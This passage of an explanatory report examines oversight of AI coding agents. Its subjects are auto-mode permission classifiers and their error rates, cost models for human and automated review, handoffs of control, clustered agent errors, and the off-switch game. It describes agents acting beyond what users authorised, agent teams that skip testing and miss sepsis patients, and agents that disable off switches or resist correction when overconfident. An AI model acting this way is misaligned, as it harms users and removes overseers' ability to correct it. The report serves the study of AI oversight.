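Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

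Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the work they were doing. For example, an engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain more work that can go badly wrong, and serious harm would be more common in them even if both methods caught the same share of mistakes.

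The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report the share of sessions flagged in each mode. That share could be higher in auto mode, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto-mode sessions, manual mode would have 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 and auto mode would have 0.72, which would reverse the ranking.

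Among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This comparison isn't randomised either, and the most productive developers may have switched first. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so some increase in output is plausible. But more pull requests also mean more code for people to review, and the count doesn't measure their quality. A company could settle both questions by randomly assigning each team a default mode and recording harm, finished work and review time for every session.

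### An automated check in the refund example

Suppose the shop replaces its attentive human reviewer with an automated check that costs one cent per refund and stops 89% of wrong refunds, the rate from Anthropic's experiment. False blocks are as common and expensive as before. The table shows the cost per refund when a mistake costs $1,000.

| Policy | Checks and false blocks | Harm that gets through | Total cost |
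|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Attentive human | $2.49 | $4.00 | $6.49 |
| Automated check | $0.50 | $2.20 | $2.70 |
| Check, then human, with independent errors | $2.83 | $0.44 | $3.27 |
| Check, then human, with shared blind spots | $2.83 | $1.53 | $4.36 |

If the check caught only 80% of wrong refunds, the total would be $4.50, still cheaper than the human. One cent per check is a reasonable assumption. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of 1.9 cents for a whole coding task with its own automated reviewer, and a typical delay of about three seconds per approval.

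Adding human review after the automated check reduces harm but raises total cost. The check lets through 93% of refunds, and having a person review those costs $2.33 per original refund, including the additional false blocks. Only 0.22% of refunds are both wrong and missed by the check. If the person catches 80% of these, the review prevents an average loss of 0.0022 × 0.8 × S per original refund, which exceeds the $2.33 cost only when S is above about $1,300.

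That figure applies to reviewing every refund. About a tenth of refunds are unusual, and the agent gets 18.2% of those wrong. If the check works as well on them as on other refunds, adding human review after it saves money when a mistake costs more than about $124. At $1,000 per mistake, sending only the unusual refunds to the human lowers the average total cost from $2.70 to about $1.30.

### Shared blind spots

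These break-even figures assume that the human is as likely to catch a mistake the check missed as any other. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the testers caught mistakes in commands the check allowed at only 38% of their usual rate. If the attentive human's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 80% to about 30%, the break-even severity for reviewing every refund would rise from about $1,300 to $3,500. For a reviewer who performs like the testers, it would be about $20,500.

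The drop to 30% is a guess, because the testers stopped only six of the commands that the check allowed, and careful reviewers might miss fewer of the mistakes that software misses. Even with that drop, reviewing the unusual refunds breaks even when a mistake costs about $325, so it is still worthwhile at $1,000.

Automated reviewers also share blind spots with one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then k models are worth

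k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared language models with a cheaper kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one such judge, so there was little to gain from using one kind after the other.

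A shop would probably let either check block a refund instead of taking a vote. If each check misses 11% of wrong refunds and their misses have Kohli's correlation, both checks miss 5.0% of wrong refunds, compared with 1.2% if their misses were independent. The second check costs so little that adding it still lowers the total cost from $2.70 to $1.98. In this example, it is a better purchase than a human review of every refund, although Kohli's correlation comes from a very different task.

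The agent and its checker may also share blind spots, especially if they come from the same company. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were not Claude's own, so they don't show how often the check catches Claude's mistakes. The 52 real cases are closer to a test of this, and the check caught 83% of them.

### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. The models resisted nearly all the attacks even without an approval step, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier works. Willison wrote that he would like to see more independent confirmation.

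Independent tests have produced much worse results on a different problem, actions that go beyond what the user authorised. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old jobs without saying exactly which ones. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. Among the actions its classifier judged, the rates were 70.3% and 31.9%. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic measured accidental overstepping in ordinary work.

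Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same requests to test newer versions of three products. They then added to each request a statement of which objects the agent could change, and reran the checks on the same actions. The cost columns show what each check would cost the shop per $1,000 refund at these error rates.

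| Product | Misses, original request | False blocks | Cost | Misses, scope stated | False blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | $14.44 | 8% | 2% | $1.81 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 93% | 10% | $19.59 | 20–26% | 3% | $4.30–5.50 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 31% | $19.05 | 20% | 2% | $4.21 |

With the original requests, two of the three checks were barely better than no review, which costs $20.00. The counts are small, and the checks were inconsistent. Claude Code's check judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

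Yang and colleagues attribute most of the misses to a lack of information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that neither the request nor the tool output had stated. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old files may mean only their own. A human reviewer who didn't know this would probably approve the deletion too. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. It appeared to help Claude Code, but only because the model refused to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block.

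Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added statements, none proposed an action that exceeded the scope, and Claude Code's share of correctly completed tasks rose from 25% to 94%. One sentence from the user can therefore lower the error rate p, the miss rate and rework. The gain may be smaller for real users, who will forget some rules and get others wrong, because Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key.

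A sandbox can also give the automated reviewer better evidence. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a reviewing model what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. On 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. They ran auto mode with models from other companies, so the 14.8% may not represent the product as sold. When they put Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same models, the rate was 10.0%.

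Caper also leaves more work unfinished. Agents completed 48.6% of tasks without harm under Caper, compared with 57.4% when nothing was reviewed. Caper can rehearse only actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox. Restoring files can't take back a refund, for example, once the money has reached the customer.

### Teams of agents that check less

Some companies have agents review one another's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that this doesn't reliably make the result safer. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it was impossible to do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight others that ran on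 the same model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one and five points for the other two models. When the task was recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaves on another task.

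Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. That figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome and could have been more likely to label behaviour as negligent in runs that ended badly.

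Reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the finished program's safety and had the authority to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on goals designed to conflict, but the results point to a weakness in any check that judges one action at a time. Each command used to write the sepsis program could be harmless, so there would be no reason for a classifier like auto mode's to block any of them.

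### Where people should still review

Anthropic says auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure. The review rule supports this advice only if the reviewer is careful. Suppose one in 1,000 commands on a live database is harmful and each harmful command costs $200,000, with the other figures unchanged. After the automated check, a human review costs $2.37 per command. A reviewer who catches 30% of what the check missed prevents an expected loss of $6.70 per command, while one who catches 5.2%, as the testers did, prevents $1.14. The engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode for production work verifies each of the agent's actions by hand. Someone who switches to manual approval but approves the prompts without checking them would do better to keep auto mode on.

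## Moving control between human and agent during a task

The engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode for production work chooses a level before the work begins. He could also change it partway through, taking over when the agent misreads an error message and returning the job once it is back on track. Each of these changes is a handoff, a transfer of control over the ongoing task rather than over a single decision.

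A fixed level of human control takes up more of a person's attention than necessary when the agent is doing well and provides too little oversight when it is struggling. But someone who takes over mid-task has to find out what the agent has done, and meanwhile the work either stops or continues unsupervised. Switching control is worthwhile only if the risk rises enough, and stays high long enough, to justify the handoffs.

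### Planning who decides, and for how long

In 2000, ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California let software agents, each called Friday, manage their meetings (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*). The hardest thing for a Friday to judge was whether its owner would reach a meeting on time. The owner usually knew better, but might not answer when asked.

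The first version of the Friday agent learned from examples when to ask its owner for a decision. If the owner didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then made it act alone after five minutes without a reply. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after this time limit passed. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

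Scerri and colleagues replaced this rule with transfer-of-control strategies, which are sequences of handoffs planned in advance. In their notation, the five-minute rule is H(5)A, meaning the human has control for up to five minutes and then the agent decides. A strategy can also include an action D that gains time, such as postponing the meeting. Under HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, asks again, and finally decides alone.

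To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each. Let Q_H and Q_A be the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, W(t) the cost of still having no decision at time t, and P(t) the probability density of a reply at time t. If the agent asks and then takes control back at time T, the expected utility is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] · [Q_A − W(T)]

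The first term covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the case in which nobody answers. If the person is equally likely to reply in any minute, at a rate ρ, the best T satisfies

W′(T) = ρ(Q_H − Q_A)

The agent should stop waiting for the human's reply when the harm from another minute of delay would exceed the expected benefit of waiting. That benefit is the probability that the human replies in that minute, multiplied by how much better the human's decision would be than the agent's.

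Friday's users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their workstations and an hour to answer one on a handheld device. Suppose an agent repairing a server asks an engineer whose decision would be worth $500 more than its own, and that delay costs $2 a minute after one minute, $4 a minute after two, and so on. The agent should wait up to 50 minutes for an engineer at a workstation, though an answer will almost always come much sooner. It should wait only about four minutes for an engineer with a handheld device. If delay instead costs the same every minute, the agent should either never ask or wait until the engineer answers.

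Buying time for a person to reply helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, because extra time makes no difference if the person answers at once or never answers. An agent repairing a server might buy time by making the site read-only while it waits.

The final version of Friday chose the best action for each of 2,800 possible situations per meeting and could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could add rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime. For a small meeting with the owner in the office, the model's value for acting alone was 14.8, compared with −277 for asking and waiting forever and 41.9 for asking with a time limit. For a large meeting with the owner away from the department, asking with a time limit and acting alone both had a value of 14.6.

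Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. None of the earlier serious mistakes happened again. But there was no comparison group, and the users also adapted to the agents. Some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

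As the harm from postponing a meeting rose, Friday's policy was to ask its owner more often at first, then less often. When postponing would do little harm, a mistake mattered little and the agent could act alone. When postponing would do great harm, the agent could confidently rule it out. The owner's judgement was most valuable between these extremes. Similarly, human review was the cheapest option for the refund agent only at moderate severities.

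Friday's model assumes that any answer it gets is right, but Anthropic's experiment with testers gives good reason to doubt this. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend transfer-of-control strategies for today's agents, but say the models must allow for uncertainty about what a tool will do and whether anyone can reverse its effects. An action may already be under way when control moves, and transferring control doesn't help if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to use it.

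Later researchers had software learn from experience when to transfer control. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), a software manager much like the one in the grid experiments gave control of a simulated car to one of two programs, one standing in for a human driver and the other for an automated one. The chosen driver kept control until the car broke a limit, for example by getting too close to another vehicle. When one driver was much better, the manager learned to prefer that driver. When the two were more evenly matched, the team sometimes reached about 187% of what the better driver achieved alone. But the manager acts only after the car has broken a limit, and its model cannot explicitly represent how one mistake makes the next more likely.

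### When one error signals more

A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may lead it to misdiagnose the next problem. A Hawkes process is a standard model of events that cluster in this way. Each incident raises the rate of further incidents, and the effect fades with time. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α·e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

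where μ is the base rate and the sum runs over all earlier incidents, which happened at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the rate by α, and τ sets how slowly the increase fades. The propagation factor β in the model of a whole deployment also represents errors that lead to other errors, but it doesn't show when they will happen, so it can't help anyone decide when to take over.

Suppose an agent has a base rate of 0.1 incidents an hour. Each incident raises the rate by 0.6 an hour, and this increase decays with a time constant τ of one hour. An incident then directly triggers an average of 0.6 others, which can trigger more, so the long-run average is 0.25 incidents an hour. Each incident costs $100 and each handoff costs $10. Human control costs an extra $30 an hour but prevents every incident. The table compares this agent with one that has the same average rate but whose incidents are independent.

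| Policy | Cost per hour, clustered incidents | Cost per hour, independent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent throughout | $25 | $25 |
| Person throughout | $30 | $30 |
| Person takes over for two hours after each incident | $16 | $30 |

When incidents cluster, switching control costs much less than either fixed level. When they don't, taking over after an incident is pointless because the agent is no more likely to err than before. Even with clustering, switching is cheaper than leaving the agent in charge only if each handoff costs less than about $61.

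### Evidence from agent logs

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) examined records of real agents to see whether incidents cluster. They counted invalid actions and false claims about the project as incidents. In one session, a coding agent tried to open a script using the wrong path, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the code containing that step.

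The main dataset consists of 163 GitHub sessions from five software projects. The models were fitted to 85 sessions and tested on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. A Hawkes-type model, which takes earlier incidents into account, predicted the timing of incidents better than a model that used only the project, the type of AI model and the length of the session so far. The gain in log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well a model predicts what happened, was 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), or a likelihood about 21% higher per incident on average. When the models also predicted the kind of incident, the gain was 15.3.

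The second dataset, from the benchmark ODCV-Bench, has 950 runs with 9,017 scored decisions. A technical failure, such as a tool call missing a required argument, occurred in 270 of those decisions. Incident history improved predictions here too, by 4.2 units of log-likelihood per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0), or about 15% per failure.

The evidence from GitHub is limited. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one incident, and only 23 of the 52 incidents followed an earlier one in the same session. Yan and colleagues enlarged the test set after exploring the data. On the original 26 test sessions, the gain in predicting timing was 1.9, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5, which includes zero. They call the analysis exploratory and the labels provisional.

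Better prediction also doesn't show that errors cause other errors. Yan and colleagues note that hidden differences in difficulty can produce clusters of errors too, because an agent given a hard task will make several mistakes even if none leads to another. An incident is a good reason to take over in either case, but when to return control depends on the explanation. If errors trigger errors, the risk falls during an incident-free period with a person in charge, whereas a task that is too hard for the agent will be just as hard after a break. A company could distinguish the two by returning control at random times and recording whether the agent does better after longer breaks.

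### A controller that remembers incidents

Yan and colleagues then simulated a project with two modes. In the human mode, a person does the work with AI assistance and decides how much effort to spend checking. In the agent mode, a fixed AI policy does the work with only a minimal automatic safeguard. A controller trained with reinforcement learning decides when to switch modes.

The controller receives the time, the project's current quality, the current mode and a record of past incidents. The record consists of 40 numbers. Each rises by one when an incident of its type occurs, then decays at its own rate, so together they reflect both recent and older incidents. In agent mode, the controller also receives the agent's recommendation. It doesn't receive the true incident rate or how far earlier mistakes have distorted the agent's recommendations.

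In human mode, the controller chooses how much productive work to do, how much effort to spend on checking, and how urgently to return control to the agent. In agent mode, it chooses only how urgently to return control to the human. Urgency sets the rate of switching, so the exact time of a switch is random. At the highest rate allowed, a switch takes an average of 0.25 time units in a run of eight, and 37% of switches take longer. Yan and colleagues therefore say the model does not cover emergency stops.

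The controller maximises the expected value of

final quality + quality along the way − operating and checking costs − urgency charge − handoff fees − instability penalty

The fixed operating cost is 3.25 per time unit in human mode and 1.5 in agent mode, and each handoff costs 0.2. The urgency charge penalizes keeping the switching rate high for long. The instability penalty grows with the squared changes in quality, so one large setback adds more to it than several small ones with the same total loss.

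Checking weakens the effect of past incidents on the rate of new ones. At full effort it removes that effect but does not change the base rate. The table shows average scores over 4,096 simulated runs from each starting mode. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Policy | Starting with the agent | Starting with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal controller with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
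| Learned controller with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned controller that sees only incident counts | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent alone | −98.1 | – |
| Human alone | – | −96.0 |

The controller with incident memory scored 4.5 points higher than the agent alone and 1.4 points higher than the human alone. These margins equal the extra fixed penalty for having a person in charge for about a third and about a tenth of the run, respectively. Without the memory, the controller did worse than the human alone. But the memory did not improve scores under two other common training methods, so its benefit depends on how the controller learns.

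Stronger clustering led the controller to use the person more. The runs in the next table start with the agent in control.

| Setting | Time under human control | Incidents per run |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering at half the baseline strength | 0.9% | 5.60 |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 5.40 |
| Clustering at 1.5 times the baseline strength | 73.6% | 5.13 |
| Human's fixed cost at 0.75 times the baseline | 76.0% | 5.05 |
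| Human's fixed cost at 1.25 times the baseline | 13.7% | 6.20 |

Incidents fell as clustering grew stronger, because the controller brought in the person for more of the run. When the person became more expensive, the controller used them for shorter periods but had them check harder, and incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 per run. Checking cannot prevent the 4.8 incidents per run that come from the base rate, so preventable incidents rose more than fivefold, from about 0.25 to 1.40 per run.

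These figures also contain some training noise. When Yan and colleagues doubled the handoff fee and trained a new controller, it scored −96.2 from a human start. The original controller makes about two handoffs per run, so the higher fee would have lowered its score by only about 0.4 points, to about −95.1. The new controller had therefore not found the best policy, and the published intervals do not include this kind of error. Noise is unlikely to explain effects as large as those of clustering and human cost on human time, and these effects went in the same directions when Yan and colleagues varied both together.

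The simulation can't show that switching would work as well in practice, because it assumes the benefits of supervision. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which outside feedback, including feedback from people, helped language models repair code, but nobody has measured how much checking reduces later incidents in work like this. The simulation also assumes that the controller learns of each incident immediately. In the GitHub session, noticing the false claim about the setup step required comparing it with code the agent had read earlier, which a busy supervisor might not do for hours. The simulation also sets a low cost for handoffs. If the run were an eight-hour day, a handoff would cost as much as the difference in fixed cost between the person and the agent over about seven minutes, which is little time to understand a project in trouble.

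### Relying on a person to step in

When Yan and colleagues' controller orders a switch, the switch is certain to happen soon. In many real systems, though, a person has to notice the problem and choose to intervene. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes the possibility that the person doesn't do so.

In one model, a person and an autonomous system share the same goal, and either can control a robot. While the system is in control, it can request a handoff, and the person then always takes over. Without a request, the person can still try to override the system, which succeeds with probability θ. θ is high for an attentive person and low for someone who is tired or trusts the system too much. The model assigns a cost of k_H to the person's effort in switching and k_A to a request by the system.

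Let Δ be the amount by which human control would lower the expected cost of the rest of the task. Relying on the person to step in unprompted has an expected saving of θΔ, so it is worthwhile when

Δ > k_H / θ

A request raises the chance of a takeover from θ to 1, so it is worth adding when

Δ > k_A / (1 − θ)

There is a range in which relying on the person is the best choice only if the first threshold is below the second, which requires

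θ > k_H / (k_H + k_A)

With k_H = 0.3 and k_A = 0.2, as in Banik and Hovakimyan's simulation, the system should count on the person to step in only if θ is above 0.6. If θ is 0.7, an unprompted takeover is worthwhile when it would save at least 0.43, and the system should request one when it would save more than 0.67. If θ is 0.3, the system should never wait for the person to step in, and should request a handoff whenever human control would save more than 0.5, the combined cost of the two switches. The published rule would transfer control for a saving of only 0.29, which is less than the handoff costs.

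A more attentive person is therefore justified in taking over unprompted for smaller problems, and the system should interrupt that person only for larger ones. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating θ from records of how often a person steps in when the system hasn't asked. But a low rate could also mean that the person saw no reason to step in, so a company would have to look only at cases where stepping in would clearly have helped.

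The policy was tested on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with programs standing in for both the human and the autonomous system, and with preset values of θ. Its average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human had control throughout and 45.6 when the autonomous system did. Those are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simpler rule, which gave control to the human whenever the drone was far enough off target, had the highest cost, 55.3, so a poor switching rule can be worse than never switching.

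The descent lasts three seconds, with an average of 1.8 switches. A person who had been paying attention to something else would hardly have touched the controls before it ended.

### Slow and unprepared takeovers

The best measurements of how long people need to take back control come from cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. The driver may read or watch a video but must take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers and defines takeover time as the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

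In one analysis of 520 cases from the literature, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A set of 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds. Times also vary widely within studies. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports an average of 3.98 seconds, but the slowest takeover took 16.30 seconds, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 450 metres.

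Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so a system designed around the average will give the slow ones too little time. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds between the request to take over and the hazard, but Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is too short for most drivers in real conditions. They propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended total was about six seconds longer than the average takeover time, a buffer more than twice as long as the takeover itself.

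Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars reached the limits of their ability to stay in lane. On average, one issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, so the drivers were responsible for the outcome but had almost no chance to change it.

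Liang and colleagues found that results improve as warning time rises above what the driver needs, then get somewhat worse if the warning is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. The best warning time also depends on how success is measured. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Drivers can therefore take the controls before they are ready to use them.

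These times don't apply directly to people who supervise agents on computers. An engineer can click "take over" in a second, then spend half an hour reading logs to find out which files the agent has changed. The handoff cost includes that reading and the time the engineer spends explaining the current state to the agent before returning control. If human control costs $30 an hour, as in the clustering example, and each handoff takes two hours of this work, switching loses its advantage over leaving the agent in charge.

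Delay also reduces the benefit of taking over. In the same example, 63% of the incidents an error directly triggers happen within the first hour. If the agent keeps working while it waits, a person who arrives an hour late can no longer prevent most of them.

But an agent that edits files can usually stop, unlike a car on a motorway. If it pauses as soon as an error is found, it can't make things worse before the person is ready. It can also give notice, for example by asking for an engineer 20 minutes before it reaches a database migration. Pausing does little harm when the job can wait. When the job can't wait, the agent needs a strategy like Friday's that sets how long to wait for a reply and what to do if nobody answers.

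## Incentives to ask for review and to carry it out

An agent like Friday is useful only if it asks when it should and its owner thinks before answering. But an agent that loses time or reward whenever it asks has a reason not to, and a reviewer who gains nothing by catching a mistake may as well approve without checking. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when the agent would want to ask and the reviewer would want to check.

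### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that could take an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields zero; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

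A human who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least zero. The same must hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right side is the best the robot can do alone, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

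Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise. Acting without review is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Asking a perfect judge first is worth 9 on average, because the judge stops every harmful action and allows every good one. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, even though it expects the action to do good on average.

The robot has a reason to ask because it is uncertain. Suppose instead that its belief about U follows a bell curve with an average of 4. If the standard deviation is 18, asking a perfect judge adds about 5.4 to the expected value. If the standard deviation is 2, asking adds only 0.02, because the robot is already nearly sure that the action is good.

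The human's decision also has to depend on U. If a reviewer approves 97% of proposals at random, asking is worth 0.97 × 4 = 3.88, less than acting alone. The reviewer's decisions are then no more informative than lightning that occasionally disables the robot, and a robot whose goal is to help people has good reason to avoid both.

### Asking an imperfect judge

Now suppose the judge approves 97% of good actions and 86.4% of bad ones. The second figure is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. The first is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users approve, used here as a rough stand-in for good actions. Asking is then worth

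0.9 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 50 = 8.73 − 4.32 = 4.41

That is 0.41 more than acting alone yields, so asking is worthwhile only if its cost is below 0.41. With a perfect judge, asking would be worthwhile at any cost below 5.

This is the same review rule, where the review cost is the cost of asking and the cost of a false block is the value lost when a good action is blocked. An agent with its principal's goals and the right figures would ask exactly when the principal would want a review.

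A fully cooperative agent would also stop asking a bad reviewer. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if the catch rate exceeds 5.4%, even when asking takes no time or effort. The testers' catch rate was about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the agent would do slightly better to act alone than to ask them. With the 13.6% catch rate and effortless asking, the agent should act alone if the chance of harm is below 4.2%, ask if it is between 4.2% and 18.3%, and drop the action if it is higher. A reviewer who always judged correctly would be worth asking at any chance of harm between zero and 100%.

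Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent shouldn't always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to equip with a big red off switch for the toddler. To study less extreme cases, they assume that the human allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from asking is

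Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human responds to the real value of the action. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random.

Under this formula, people are most likely to make mistakes when little is at stake, and a harmful action has at most a 50% chance of approval, whatever the value of β. The general comparison between acting and asking still applies to people like Anthropic's testers, but the formula greatly underestimates how often they make mistakes.

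### When the agent is wrongly certain

Suppose the agent in the example estimates a 1% chance of harm when the actual chance is 10%. It expects a perfect judge to add 0.5 to the value of the action, when the judge would add 5. If asking reduces that value by 1, the agent skips a check that would have brought a net gain of 4. It would do the same even if it cared only about its user.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, an agent that is certain of U has no reason to defer to a human who might err, because it expects any disagreement to be the human's mistake. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Carey showed that an agent with mistaken assumptions about people's rationality or values can also keep resisting correction, even though its designers built it to learn what people want.

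Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should give the agent an accurate measure of its own uncertainty, rather than make it as doubtful as possible. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra doubt made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how too much doubt makes a robot too inefficient to help anyone. The advice is sound, but it makes obedience depend on calibration, and the language models tested for escalation often misjudged their own accuracy.

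Fixed limits work no matter how confident the agent is, so its willingness to ask for review matters most for actions that nobody thought to write a rule about.

Another objection is that the original game assumes the human knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets both sides see only part of the situation, and shows that an agent that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer. An engineer may add nothing by reviewing a command that the agent understands better, unless the engineer knows something the agent doesn't, such as that a folder belongs to another team. Obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information, can make the agent defer less. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies the case in which each side knows something the other doesn't, which is probably the usual case for coding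 agents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself whether to act. Perfect obedience also isn't the best policy if people make mistakes. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues in which a robot that acts on a person's underlying preferences can do better for them than one that follows orders. The toddler's car is an example. But an agent that is wrongly confident it understands its user would ignore orders for the same reason, so the result supports ignoring them only where someone has checked the agent's understanding.

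### What the reviewer gains by looking

The off-switch game treats the human's error rates as fixed, but a reviewer can choose how carefully to read. Suppose careful reading raises the catch rate in the example from 13.6% to 80% and takes extra effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm. It prevents an average of 3.32 units of harm per proposal (0.1 × 0.664 × 50), so the company wants the reviewer to read carefully. But if the reviewer personally bears only a fifth of the harm, careful reading saves them only 0.66 units, which is less than the effort it takes, so they will skim.

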